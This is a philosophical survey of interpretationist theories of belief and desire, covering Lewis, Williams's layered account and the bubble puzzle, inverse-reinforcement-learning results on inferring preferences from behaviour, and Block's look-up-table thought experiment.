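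Inaccessibility is a problem for attempts to repair Jeffrey's theory by adding data. James Joyce adds facts about which propositions a person is more confident of, without deriving them from her preferences. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. For example, someone might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. We can offer her a choice between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but this would not reveal her preference between the conditionals, and it is hard to devise a choice that would.

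Even ordinary preferences are harder to infer from choices than this suggests. In an example of Elliott's, Karl is cycling towards someone who is on the wrong side of the path. He prefers changing lanes to carrying on and letting the other cyclist go round him, and he prefers either to stopping. To find out whether he prefers carrying on to stopping, we might ask what he would do if he could not change lanes. But if he found that he could not, he might suppose that the other cyclist could not either, and stop. Removing an option can change what he believes, so what he would choose from the remaining options need not reveal his current preference.

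An interpreter who can draw on Karla's inner states as well as her behaviour might find out how confident she is in some other way. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson say the theorems would then be unnecessary, and Elliott would presumably agree. The trilemma is therefore a good argument against deriving attitudes from preferences alone, but it does not refute an interpretationism with other constraints.

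### Permuted contents

Rescaling changes how strongly Blanca believes and wants things, but not what her beliefs and desires are about. Other reinterpretations also change what they are about. Hilary Putnam gave an example from language. Suppose that "Paris" refers to Lima and "Lima" to Paris, and that "is pretty" is true of Lima if Paris is pretty, and of Paris if Lima is pretty. "Paris is pretty" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as before, and the same holds for all other sentences if we adjust the remaining words in the same way. So we cannot work out what words refer to just from when whole sentences are true.

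Lewis gave a related argument about attitudes in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). Suppose two possible worlds are exactly alike in everything Blanca will ever see or do, but her sister in Peru is happy in one and miserable in the other, where she still writes cheerful letters. A sensible interpretation gives the happy world a credence of 0.08 and a utility of 10, and the miserable world a credence of 0.02 and a utility of −10. Together they contribute 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to the expected utility of what Blanca does. If the two worlds swap both credences and utilities, the contribution is still 0.6. An interpretation that makes this swap for every such pair of worlds has Blanca believing that her sister is miserable and being glad of it, but it fits the same choices and the same responses to evidence. Williams's bubble puzzle uses the same freedom to change credences and utilities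 together.

The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, suspects that Lewis's principles of Charity and Rationalization exclude neither these interpretations nor any others. She argues that the principles can be "trivially confirmed by any and all instances of Karl's behavior". To treat everything that people do as maximising utility, we have to give them unknown final desires that their behaviour happens to satisfy. This is right about Rationalization if nothing restricts those desires, because whatever Karl does, we can say that he most wanted to do exactly that.

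Charity is meant to supply the restriction, but Piper also objects that it makes Karl out to be basically like us and so hides how he really differs. The more Charity restricts what Karl can want, the less trivial the principles are, but the more he resembles his interpreters. Lewis's preferred version, on which Karl shares our methods and basic values, is meant to be a middle position, but it has difficulty with someone whose basic values really are different from ours.

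### Natural properties

Lewis replied in 1983 that some contents are more eligible than others, partly because some properties are more natural. He uses Nelson Goodman's example of grue. Something is grue if it is green and someone has examined it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody has. All the emeralds that Karl has examined so far are both green and grue. We could interpret him as expecting the rest to be green, or as expecting them to be grue and therefore blue. Lewis says there is a presumption against the second interpretation, because green is a more natural property than grue. There is a similar presumption against interpreting Karl as having a basic desire that his life be long if he was not born on a Monday, and that it last an even number of weeks if he was.

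Lewis thought that naturalness was objective, so interpreters do not confer it by finding green easier to think about. This makes naturalness a useful reply to Putnam, whose reinterpretation of "is pretty" picks out a highly artificial property. But it does not help with the umbrella case, because credences of 0.25 and 0.5 in rain are both credences in rain. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson say the same of the rival credences in Jeffrey's theory. Naturalness is also little help with Blanca's sister, since misery seems to be about as natural a property as happiness. To exclude that interpretation, we have to say that a person with Blanca's experience would not find it plausible that her sister's letters are false, or would not want her sister to be unhappy.

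Philosophers disagree about the role Lewis intended for naturalness. Many read him as holding a view often called reference magnetism, which makes naturalness a constraint in its own right and takes the correct interpretation to be the best compromise between it and the other constraints. Hattiangadi, for example, compares the principles to voters, one of whom cares only about naturalness. Elliott objects that Lewis only ever treated naturalness as one of several things that make an attitude reasonable. He cites Wolfgang Schwarz's *Against Magnetism* (2014) and passages in which Lewis lists naturalness beside the other principles of humanity.

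The 1983 article gives some support to the magnetist reading, because Lewis says that "the saving constraint concerns the content" and not the thinker. But he also says in the same discussion that the attitudes should be reasonable for someone who has lived the subject's life, which fits Elliott's reading better. Whatever Lewis meant, interpretationists should prefer Elliott's reading, because many of the bad interpretations involve perfectly natural contents.

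### One policy, several planners

So far, every interpretation has treated the agent as maximising expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They consider inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to infer what someone wants from their behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, much like a utility. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each situation. A planner turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all of the agent's reasoning abilities and biases.

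The observer knows the entire policy, and also how the world responds to each action, so watching the agent for longer would not help. The task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. Suppose that Blanca's policy is to take her umbrella when the sky is dark and to leave it when the sky is clear. Here are three ways to split it:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else |
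| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent: follows this policy whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything |

All three produce exactly the same behaviour. More realistic splits have opposites too. If Blanca wants to stay dry and plans fairly well, she behaves just like someone who wants to get wet and plans extremely badly.

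Choosing the simplest split does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. Given the simplest pair that yields Blanca's policy, a short additional program can run the planner on the reward function to recover the policy, then use the policy to construct any of the three pairs in the table. So none of the three is much more complex than the simplest pair. Reversing a realistic pair takes only two minus signs, so simplicity also cannot distinguish what Blanca wants from its opposite.

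They also argue that the realistic pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the amount people were willing to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to reproduce this pattern. But this part of the argument is a conjecture with only informal support. Even the proved part assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the realistic pair has the shortest program.

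Interpretationists can reject two of the pairs in the table. On their view, a state counts as a desire to get wet partly because it normally leads people to do what they expect will get them wet. A state that reliably kept Blanca dry would not be that desire. But the greedy pair passes this test, because it makes her perfectly rational given a basic desire to do exactly what she does. It is Piper's trivial interpretation in mathematical form, and only a restriction on basic desires can exclude it.

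Armstrong and Mindermann call restrictions like this normative assumptions. They think people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. But the agreement is incomplete. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about what it was rational to choose, and some changed their minds when they heard arguments for the other side. Lewis says the standard in Charity has to be ours, so if we do not all have the same standard, some of the indeterminacy will return.

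### When behaviour does reveal a reward

Observers can learn much more if they know the planner. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider agents who usually choose the better option but sometimes choose a worse one, with a probability that depends on how much worse it is. Under a typical version of this rule, an agent for whom leaving the umbrella is worth 7.5 and taking it is worth 6.5 would leave it on about 73% of similar days. An observer who knew the rule could infer from the frequency of mistakes that the difference in value is exactly 1. A perfect maximiser would always leave the umbrella, which would show only that leaving it was better, not by how much.

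When actions have later consequences, however, there are still many rewards that fit. Someone who runs every morning may enjoy running, or may dislike it and do it for the sake of her health. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, λ the amount of randomness in her choices, γ the weight she gives to the future, and T(s′|s, a) the probability that the action leads to state s′. Then a reward function f fits her behaviour if, for some function v,

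f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

where the sum is over the possible next states. Here v(s) is how good it is for the agent to be in state s, taking the future into account. We can choose v freely, and her behaviour will be the same. With n states and k actions there are n × k rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n of them open.

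Cao and colleagues prove that one can recover the rewards, apart from a constant, by observing behaviour under two different values of γ or in sufficiently different environments. For example, if the runner keeps running in an environment where running does nothing for her health, she probably enjoys it. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds an easily checked condition that is necessary and sufficient for the method to work.

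Such results matter in practice, because a reward that merely reproduces past behaviour may fail when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the economic and machine-learning literature in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and describe a study of Denmark's very high tax on new cars. The tax had varied little, so past data could not directly show what would happen if the government cut it. Economists estimated what people wanted from cars and used that to predict how they would respond. In another project, researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

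These methods assume that the agent's planner is at least roughly of a known kind. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how far real behaviour can depart from the standard models before those models lead to false conclusions about the reward. The agent may also still be learning to act well. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove that some methods can still infer such an agent's rewards, and that in other cases no method can guarantee this.

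Cao and colleagues also assume that the observer knows the probabilities on which the agent acts. An interpreter does not know these in advance, because they are the agent's beliefs. On both interpretations of Blanca, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 6.5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 7.5, so both predict that she will leave it on 73% of days. Her mistakes are therefore no evidence about which interpretation is right. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what an observer can conclude when an agent's picture of the world is itself uncertain. It considers which actions are possible on all the pictures that fit the agent's past behaviour, without trying to find a single correct picture. This may be enough for someone who only wants to know what the agent might do next, but an interpretationist wants to know what the agent believes, and so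 needs some further reason to prefer one picture to another.

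## Williams's layered account

Two interpretations can predict all the same actions from Blanca but assign her different beliefs. Williams hopes to choose between them by changing Lewis's method in two ways. First, he gives the interpreter more to start with, because on his view Blanca's perceptions and intentions already have content before her beliefs are interpreted. Second, he holds that a good interpretation should make her attitudes fit together and, as far as possible, have her believe what her evidence supports and want what she has reason to want. If she has just read a reliable forecast that puts the chance of rain at 25%, a credence of 0.25 is more reasonable than one of 0.5, even though she would leave her umbrella behind in either case.

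In his 2020 book, Williams developed an account with three layers. Perceptions and intentions get their content from biological function. Beliefs and desires get theirs from whichever interpretation makes the agent most rational, given what she perceives and how she is disposed to act. Public language gets its content from thought, by convention.

### Perceptions and intentions

Source intentionality is the content of perceptions and intentions. Williams introduces it with a thermostat whose sensor is a strip of two metals that bends by different amounts at different temperatures. The thermostat can keep the room at a steady temperature only if particular room temperatures produce particular bends. Each bend therefore has a function, and it represents the temperature that is supposed to produce it. If someone holds a match to the strip in a cold room, the strip misrepresents the room as hot.

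Williams treats perception in the same way, using a simplified form of the philosopher Karen Neander's theory. A perceptual state has the content p if and only if its function, within the perceptual system, is to occur in response to p. Natural selection can supply such functions without a designer. The direction is reversed for intentions, whose content is the movement they have the function of producing.

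*Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire* (Pautz 2021) applies this to Sally, a remote human ancestor with no language. Sally sees a ripe tomato and picks it. Her perception has the content that a red, round thing is there, and her decision has the content that she will move her hand in a certain direction, so neither is about food. Functions also depend on history, so Williams denies that a physical duplicate of Sally formed by pure chance would perceive anything as red or round. Pautz finds this implausible because the duplicate would have the same conscious experience.

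Function alone does not explain what beliefs are about. Suppose Sally has good evidence that her garden wall will last until tomorrow and believes that it will, but the wall falls down. A thermostat that registered the wrong temperature would be faulty or in abnormal conditions, but nothing went wrong in Sally. So we cannot say her belief is about whatever produces it when she is functioning properly. Desires have the same problem. Harry wants world peace and does not get it because his influence is limited, not because his mind has malfunctioned. Some philosophers hope that a more sophisticated theory of function will cover these cases. Williams keeps the simple theory for perceptions and intentions, and uses interpretation for the states between them.

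### Coherence and good reasons

Sally sees a tomato and picks it because of two inner states, one that works like a belief and one that works like a desire. The obvious interpretation is that she believes a tomato is there and wants to eat it. In Pautz's example of a perverse interpretation, she believes a chunk of mud is there and wants to eat mud. This belief and desire fit each other and explain why she reaches out. They are also consistent with her seeing something red and round, if we add that she has always thought red, round things on vines were mud.

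The mud interpretation does well on structural rationality, which is coherence among attitudes. This includes having consistent beliefs and choosing means suited to one's ends. But the interpretation makes Sally substantively irrational, because substantive rationality requires responding correctly to reasons, including through good inductive reasoning. Nothing in her experience suggests that mud grows on vines, and she has no reason to want to eat it. Williams therefore counts the interpretation as wrong.

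The first layer helps here because it supplies some of Sally's reasons. In another of Pautz's examples, an enemy throws a rock at Sally and she dodges it. She is in a perceptual state whose function is to respond to things coming towards her, and this gives her a reason to believe that the rock is approaching. On a perverse interpretation, she thinks the rock is flying away, wants it to hit her, and believes that stepping aside will magically bring it back. That interpretation has her ignoring the reason her perceptual state gives her.

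Reasons for desire are harder to account for. Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, considers someone who keeps checking the BBC Sport website. Perhaps he wants the football scores, or perhaps he wants anteaters to belch and believes that visiting the site makes them do it. His experience clearly supports believing that the site provides football scores over believing that it makes anteaters belch. It is less clear what makes the desire for anteaters to belch unreasonable, and Pautz notes that Williams says less about reasons for desire than about reasons for belief. This gap is serious because only a restriction on basic desires could exclude the interpretation on which Blanca simply wants to do exactly what she does. Williams's standard implies such a restriction, but it remains largely unspecified.

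### The bubble puzzle

The bubble puzzle is Williams's main argument that an interpreter who already knows what people perceive and intend still needs substantive rationality. Williams developed the puzzle in *Representational Scepticism* (2016) from a brief argument that Lewis gave in 1984.

Karl sees some banknotes on the far end of a seesaw, out of reach. He hits the near end so that the notes fly up and he can catch them. On the obvious interpretation, he wants to be rich in an ordinary world and thinks he lives in one. On another, he believes things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and he wants to be rich in a world like that. Both interpretations explain why he hits the seesaw.

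Karl's bubble is the part of the world that is enough to settle what evidence he receives and what he does. To see why coherence does not restrict his attitudes to anything outside it, group together all the possible worlds that agree about everything he could perceive or do, and call each group a cell. The value of a cell c for him is the average utility of its worlds, weighted by how likely he thinks each world is if c is true:

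v(c) = Σ p(w|c) × v(w)

The value of an action A is the average value of the cells in which he performs it:

v(A) = Σ p(c|A) × v(c)

New evidence rules out whole cells but does not change the proportions within the cells that remain. So if two interpretations agree on the credence and value of every cell, they agree on the value of every action, whatever Karl learns. Within a cell, we can rearrange his attitudes as we like. Suppose that a cell contains an ordinary world and a void world, which is exactly like it inside the bubble but has nothing at all outside:

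| Interpretation | Ordinary world | Void world | Credence and value of the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | credence 0.09, utility 10 | credence 0.01, utility 0 | 0.10 and 9 |
| Swapped | credence 0.01, utility 0 | credence 0.09, utility 10 | 0.10 and 9 |
| All on the void | credence 0 | credence 0.10, utility 9 | 0.10 and 9 |
| Evenly spread | credence 0.05, utility 9 | credence 0.05, utility 9 | 0.10 and 9 |

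Lewis described this swap, and the case of Blanca's sister in Peru has the same structure. If coherence were the only standard, there would be no fact about whether people ever think about distant stars or only about a local region in which it looks as if there are stars. The size of the bubble depends on one's theory of perception. It is enormous if we perceive the stars themselves and tiny if we perceive only our own sensations, but there is always something outside it, so Williams holds that everyone faces some version of the bubble puzzle.

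The calculation above uses evidential decision theory, in which an action counts as evidence about which world one is in. Lewis preferred causal decision theory, which holds fixed whatever the action cannot affect, and his swap does not work under that theory. In Williams's example, someone is deciding whether to announce a progressive tax. She is 98% confident that the world is ordinary, where announcing the tax is worth 10 to her and keeping quiet is worth 0. She gives the other 2% to a world with hellfire outside her bubble, which is worth −100 whatever she does. She is equally likely to make the announcement in both kinds of world. (Williams's own credences add up to 0.98, which seems to be a slip.) Announcing is worth 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 7.8. If we swap only the two worlds in which she announces the tax, her credence in hellfire rises to 0.5 and the value of announcing falls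 to −45. But if we also swap the worlds in which she keeps quiet, her credence in hellfire becomes 0.98 and the hellfire worlds take on the utilities that the ordinary worlds had. Announcing is then worth 7.8 again, so the bubble puzzle arises for causal decision theory too.

Siantonas illustrates the solution with Lucy, who is in Leeds and buying a house in York. On one interpretation, she believes the house is in York now. On a second, she believes there is nothing beyond her bubble, and signs the contract only because she wants to sleep in a house of that description next Tuesday. The second interpretation is coherent, but her experience gives her every reason to think York continues to exist when she leaves it, so the first interpretation makes her more rational.

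On a third interpretation, Lucy has no opinion about whether the house exists now. Ruling this out requires the stronger assumption that it is irrational for her to suspend judgement, not merely rational for her to believe that the house exists. Siantonas reports that Williams calls a theory of knowledge and justification with this consequence "intolerantly anti-sceptical". Williams needs such a theory but does not supply one, and some philosophers would say that suspending judgement is permissible here. If they are right, it may be indeterminate whether Lucy believes that her house exists.

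### From thought to language

Williams follows Lewis on the third layer. Conventions connect the sentences a speaker actually uses with her beliefs, and the correct theory of meaning for her language is the simplest one that fits these connections. This theory also gives meanings to sentences she has never uttered. Lewis measured simplicity by the length of definitions in a vocabulary for fundamental physical properties, but Williams measures it by their length in the speaker's own basic concepts. In doing so, he assumes that human thought has a language-like structure, with recurring parts that work like words.

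Sharing a language also affects thought. If two people express their concepts with the same word, that is some reason to interpret the concepts alike. Williams says this is consistent with treating thought as more basic than language, because the word's meaning still comes from what people think.

Pautz objects that some beliefs seem to require a language. It would be strange to say that Sally, before she had a language, believed that there were exactly 1,920,762,973 grains of sand in front of her, however she behaved. He suggests that interpretation gives us our simple beliefs, and that we have more sophisticated ones by accepting sentences with the right meanings. In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) describes a shepherd without a language who remembers each sheep that enters a pen and shuts the gate after the eleventh. If the shepherd can believe that there are eleven sheep, Williams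 argues, someone with a vastly better memory could have beliefs about millions. Language would then be very useful for such thoughts, but not part of what gives them their content. The reply shows that beliefs about numbers do not obviously need words, but Pautz could still insist that the shepherd must be aware of the sheep he is counting, and not just have a mechanism that counts them for him.

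### What particular concepts refer to

Williams uses the general theory to predict what some concepts refer to. One prediction is that moral concepts have a stable reference:

1. Sally has a concept W, and when she judges that someone has done something W, she tends to blame them.
2. The correct interpretation makes her as rational as possible overall, so, other things being equal, it makes this step from judgement to blame rational.
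3. It is rational to blame people for doing what is morally wrong, but not for doing what is merely unusual.
4. So W refers to moral wrongness.

Suppose another community has a concept with the same connection to blame, but applies it to lending money at interest, which Sally's community thinks harmless. By the same steps, their concept also refers to wrongness. The two communities therefore disagree about whether lending at interest is wrong, rather than talking about different things. The argument depends heavily on the third step. If what it is rational to blame people for differed between communities, the reference of moral concepts could differ too.

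A second prediction concerns natural properties. Lewis said that green is more eligible than grue to be the content of a thought, and Williams tries to derive something like this from rationality. Suppose Sally uses the concept *red* to form general hypotheses that explain what she sees. Inferring a hypothesis as the best explanation is reasonable only if it is a good explanation, and a hypothesis about bizarre, artificial properties cannot be a good explanation. So an interpretation on which *red* refers to redness makes her more rational than one on which it refers to something like grue. Pautz points out that the argument does not cover concepts we do not use in explanations, such as *game*.

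Imogen Dickie objects that this makes reference depend too much on a cooperative world. In her example, as Williams describes it, Sally lives in a world where red balls seem to turn upwards, but a demon is actually hitting them about with a tennis racquet on a whim, regardless of their colour. Redness then explains no more than its artificial rivals do, so an interpretation that uses it seems to make Sally no more rational than one that uses a rival. Yet if she is watching a ball, she can surely think about it. Dickie's explanation, as Heck reports it in *Cognitive Hunger*, is that Sally's beliefs are about the ball if, given how she justifies them, it would be bad luck for them not to fit the ball and not mere luck for them to fit it.

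Williams replies that Sally is reasoning well from biased data. Her belief that red balls turn upwards is false but justified, because a good explanation has to be simple, predict the data and use the right kind of properties, but need not be true. Dickie could say that redness is not the right kind of property in a world where it explains nothing. Williams answers with Alvin Plantinga's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a properly functioning system that aims at truth and reliably reaches it in normal circumstances. He says that the demon's world is abnormal, even for people who have always lived there, because in a normal world every property suited to explanation does explain something.

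This answers the example, but only because of how Williams defines "normal". His main argument for that definition is that it lets him say Sally's belief is justified. He acknowledges that he has not refuted Dickie's general claim that something can prevent a person from responding to reasons without affecting what her thoughts are about.

### Normative facts and reduction

Williams wants to explain representation without presupposing it. He thinks causes and functions are not enough for this, so he also takes certain normative facts as basic, namely facts about when evidence justifies a belief and when beliefs and desires justify an action. He allows that physical facts may ground these normative facts but does not say how.

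If the account succeeds, it explains belief and desire in terms of function and justification. That is a substantial reduction, but not a reduction to facts that a physicist could state. Chalmers says in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism* that a fully naturalistic version would need to identify the non-normative features that make attitudes rational, and that it is not clear there are any. Even if there are, finding them would be a huge task. So part of Lewis's original question, how physical facts settle what Karl believes, becomes the question of how they settle what he ought to believe.

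The account may also be circular. Dickie (2017), in *2 reference and justification*, anticipates this objection to her own theory. The explanation is circular if what a belief is about depends on how it is justified, justification depends on truth, and truth depends on what the belief is about. Williams faces a similar problem when he adopts Plantinga's idea, because it involves systems that aim at true beliefs. He can probably avoid it, because the interpreter does not have to know which of Sally's beliefs are true. The interpreter can compare how well justified Sally would be if her states had the contents each candidate interpretation assigns.

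### Chalmers's objections

Chalmers thinks Williams uses more resources than he needs. If perceptions already have content, beliefs can inherit it. Suppose that Sally can see up to 100 metres, and that her perception can represent two things as a metre apart. If the same representation occurs in her thoughts, she can combine many such distances to think about something 200 metres away, outside her bubble. This solves the puzzle using only perception and logic, without appealing to good inductive reasoning.

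Williams replies that this requires more than his first layer provides, because that layer explains the content of whole perceptual states but not of parts that might stand for distance. We could try to extend the explanation by saying that one part has the function of responding to things a metre apart. The difficulty is that another relation holds between things a metre apart inside the bubble and between quite different things outside it. Every event that has triggered Sally's perceptions, or her ancestors', is an instance of both relations, so her perceptual system seems to have the function of responding to one just as much as to the other. Williams admits that a better theory of perceptual content might solve this, so Chalmers has a promising research programme, though it does not yet offer a simpler solution.

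Chalmers also doubts that morality or induction has much to do with whether someone has beliefs. We can easily imagine an entirely amoral person and, slightly less easily, someone who refuses to learn from experience. It is much harder to imagine someone who rejects the simplest deductions, or who always does what she thinks will frustrate her aims. This suggests that coherence matters much more than substance when we interpret people.

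A defender of Williams can accept that amoral people exist. As Pautz explains, the correct interpretation minimises irrationality but need not eliminate it. If someone would rob anybody whenever she could get away with it, she may lack moral concern on every interpretation that fits her dispositions. When we imagine an amoral person, we also assume that she has ordinary beliefs about York and the stars. Coherence alone does not give her those beliefs, so the example does not show that coherence is enough. But the example does cast doubt on including morality, which the bubble puzzle does not support.

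Chalmers's last objection is that Williams's view turns into inferentialism, on which the content of a concept depends on the inferences people make with it. For example, a concept means *and* if its users find it compelling to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer either from "A and B". Williams accepts this explanation of *and*, and his treatment of moral wrongness has a similar form. Chalmers sees no need for a further theory behind these explanations. He prefers a two-tier view, in which some concepts get their content from source intentionality and the rest get theirs from key inferences that connect them to the first group and to one another.

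Williams answers that an inferentialist must specify the key inferences for every concept that any thinker could have. He has no such list for *cat* or *carburettor*, let alone for the concepts of octopuses or group agents, and he doubts that human thought is tidy enough for there to be one. Interpretationists do not need a list, because they can evaluate a whole set of attitudes at once and treat the explanations of *and* and *wrong* as approximate, local results. Williams concedes that if we count all of a person's inferences as key ones, and ask for the contents that make them most rational, inferentialism is hard to distinguish from his own view. The disagreement is then largely verbal, but whether anyone can identify the key inferences in advance is still a substantive question, and Chalmers grants that it is a difficult one.

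### Maximising knowledge instead

Timothy Williamson proposes that the correct interpretation is the one on which the agent knows the most. Siantonas illustrates this with a man who thinks he can read people's lives in their faces. He looks at a stranger and decides that she is a nurse of Greek and British ancestry. He is wrong about her, but his description fits another woman, standing out of sight behind her. If we maximised true belief, we would have to say he was thinking about the hidden woman. But he cannot know anything about the hidden woman in this way, so the knowledge-maximiser can say that he is thinking about the woman in front of him.

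Siantonas also considers cases in which knowledge seems to do better than rationality:

- Sarah suddenly remembers a man with red hair who was always talking about his squash team. It is reasonable for her to trust her memory, whoever "he" is. But she can only know that he had red hair if he is Robbie, whom she once met, and not Bob, whom she has never seen.
- Hardy, who is no mathematician, mutters, "There are that many of them." His evidence supports every truth of arithmetic, including the truth that there are 21 prime numbers between 100 and 200. That is no reason to think he believes it.

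Siantonas argues that someone who maximises rationality can reach the right answers. Sarah's memory comes from seeing Robbie, so it would be malfunctioning if it were about Bob. Hardy's evidence supports the claim about prime numbers, but he could not have based a belief in it on that evidence, and a belief held for no good reason would not be rational. These replies are plausible, but they bring rationality closer to knowledge, because they make it depend on where a belief came from and how the person arrived at it.

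Siantonas takes a position between Williams's and Williamson's, on which the correct interpretation gives people the best dispositions to acquire knowledge. A traveller who relies on the station timetable is better disposed to know when the trains leave than one who listens in on the staff, even if the timetable is occasionally wrong. Siantonas thinks that Williams leaves the standard of rationality too open, and that Williamson pays too little attention to how people are disposed to form beliefs.

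Williamson's proposal to maximise knowledge has a clear advantage with the bubble puzzle. Lucy can know that her house in York exists, so an interpretation on which she has no opinion about this credits her with less knowledge. Williamson can therefore exclude that interpretation without claiming that suspending judgement is irrational. His proposal is less helpful with degrees of belief and desires. Siantonas argues that a theory of this kind loses nothing by considering only beliefs. But a credence of 0.25 in rain is not obviously something that Blanca could know, whereas Williams can at least say that her forecast supports it.

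## How internal organisation limits the possible interpretations

On the accounts discussed so far, the interpreter relies mostly on what Blanca perceives and how she is disposed to act. The best-known reason to think that what goes on inside her matters too comes from an early 1980s thought experiment about a machine.

### A machine that looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. English has a finite number of words and people can type only so fast, so the number of possible conversations is finite too. A large team of programmers works through them all and chooses a sensible reply to everything a judge might type, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They store the results as a branching tree. The machine then works like this:

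1. The judge types a remark.
2. The machine finds the branch for that remark and prints the reply stored there.
3. The judge types another remark.
4. The machine finds the branch for the whole conversation so far, prints the reply stored there, and carries on in the same way until the hour is up.

Nobody could build this machine. Even if the judge had only 1,000 remarks to choose from at each turn, a conversation of 30 turns would require 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ branches, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. But Block needs the machine to be possible only in principle, because he is asking whether the right behaviour guarantees thought. He says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves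 against the other. The man's brilliant moves are not evidence that he is good at chess.

Block extends the example to a whole robot, which philosophers now call Blockhead. If its sensors produce a finite number of different signals, as a digital camera does, the programmers could list every possible sequence of signals and store a movement for each.

Suppose that a Blockhead has all of Blanca's dispositions. It walks to the café if it detects lights there, and it takes an umbrella if the sky is dark. Any credences and utilities that make sense of Blanca's dispositions make equally good sense of the robot's, so an interpreter who considers only evidence and behaviour has to credit it with her beliefs. Williams's first layer does not obviously prevent this, because the robot's sensors have functions, much like the metal strip in a thermostat. Lewis's appeal to inner states may not prevent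 it either. As Elliott explains, Lewis treated a person's entire system of beliefs and desires as the unit that has content, and left open whether it divides into smaller units. The Blockhead's positions in its tree are total states too. Evidence moves it between positions, and at each one it does what someone with suitably updated beliefs would do. That seems to be enough for Lewis's simplified principle of fit.

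### One inner state for each belief

In his 2020 book, Williams responded by assigning contents to separate inner states. As Pautz sets out the view, someone has a core belief that p if and only if she is in a distinct, repeatable inner state that plays the role of a belief and to which the most rationalising interpretation assigns the content p. Her core beliefs must therefore map one-to-one onto a system of inner states that causally link her experiences to her behaviour. Pautz calls this requirement the inner isomorphism constraint.

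Blockhead does not satisfy this condition. Blanca's belief that the café is open is a single state that can contribute to several actions. Together with her desire for coffee, it sends her out of the house, and together with a wish to be helpful, it leads her to tell a friend where to have lunch. In Blockhead, one entry in the tree produces the walk and another produces the advice. The programmers filled in each entry separately, so no single state contributes to both.

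Pautz objects that the constraint also excludes creatures who clearly have beliefs. He imagines an early human ancestor who has one brain state for each belief, and a twin with the same experiences and dispositions whose brain is a connectionist network. Such a network spreads information over many connections, and Pautz stipulates that this one does not divide into states like the ancestor's at any level of description. When the twin has a vivid experience of a tomato and reaches for it, he surely believes that something red and round is there. Pautz also imagines a twin with no brain, in whom signals from the sense organs directly cause non-physical experiences, which directly affect how his body moves. Pautz thinks this twin would have beliefs too.

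He adds that if your brain switched between the two kinds of organisation every hour, you would not notice, so it is implausible that you would have beliefs one hour and none the next. This argument is weaker than it looks, because noticing a change involves coming to believe that something has changed, so someone who had lost all her beliefs could not notice the loss either. Even without this argument, the constraint seems too demanding to apply to every possible thinker, and Williams withdrew it in 2021.

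### Whether only surface facts matter

Pautz draws the stronger conclusion that two people who are alike in all surface facts must have the same beliefs and desires. Surface facts include a person's experiences and mental images, what she consciously does, the sentences she accepts aloud or in inner speech, and the causal and inferential connections between these things. Williams calls Pautz's view surface supervenience.

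In one of Pautz's examples, you have an inner language that you cannot consciously access. At 10 a.m., its words for red and green swap places throughout your mind for ten seconds. Tomatoes look the same to you, you still call them red, and you would insist that your beliefs had not changed. But if each inner word keeps the content that makes you most rational overall, then for ten seconds you have wildly mistaken beliefs about colours without knowing it. In his other example, seeing a lion has always put Sally, the ancestor without a language, into an inner state that has always made her run away. One day a pebble puts her into this state, and she just reaches for the pebble. It seems wrong to say that she briefly believed there was a lion.

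Lewis drew the opposite conclusion from a similar case, his defective calculator, and allowed that a belief can, in rare cases, lack its usual causes and effects. In the pebble case, Pautz's judgement is more convincing, because nothing Sally experiences or is disposed to do has anything to do with lions.

Williams replies to surface supervenience with an imagined creature, pseudo-Blockhead. It has Sally's conscious experiences, does what she does and accepts whatever she accepts, but a massive look-up table connects its experiences to its actions. Williams says it is still "as dumb as a toaster". He aims the example at Pautz, who excludes the original Blockhead on the ground that it is not conscious.

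Pautz could answer that pseudo-Blockhead does differ from Sally on the surface, because the table connects whole experiences to whole responses and leaves out the inferences between individual beliefs. Williams asks what makes such a connection a surface fact. If the hidden steps between an experience and an action must have the right structure, then hidden facts matter. If the experience only has to occur somewhere in the causal history of the action, pseudo-Blockhead has the connection too. Pautz needs a condition between these two, and it is not clear what it would be. However, Williams's example is less persuasive than Block's, because it is hard to be sure that a creature has no beliefs about tomatoes if it consciously sees them and talks to itself about them.

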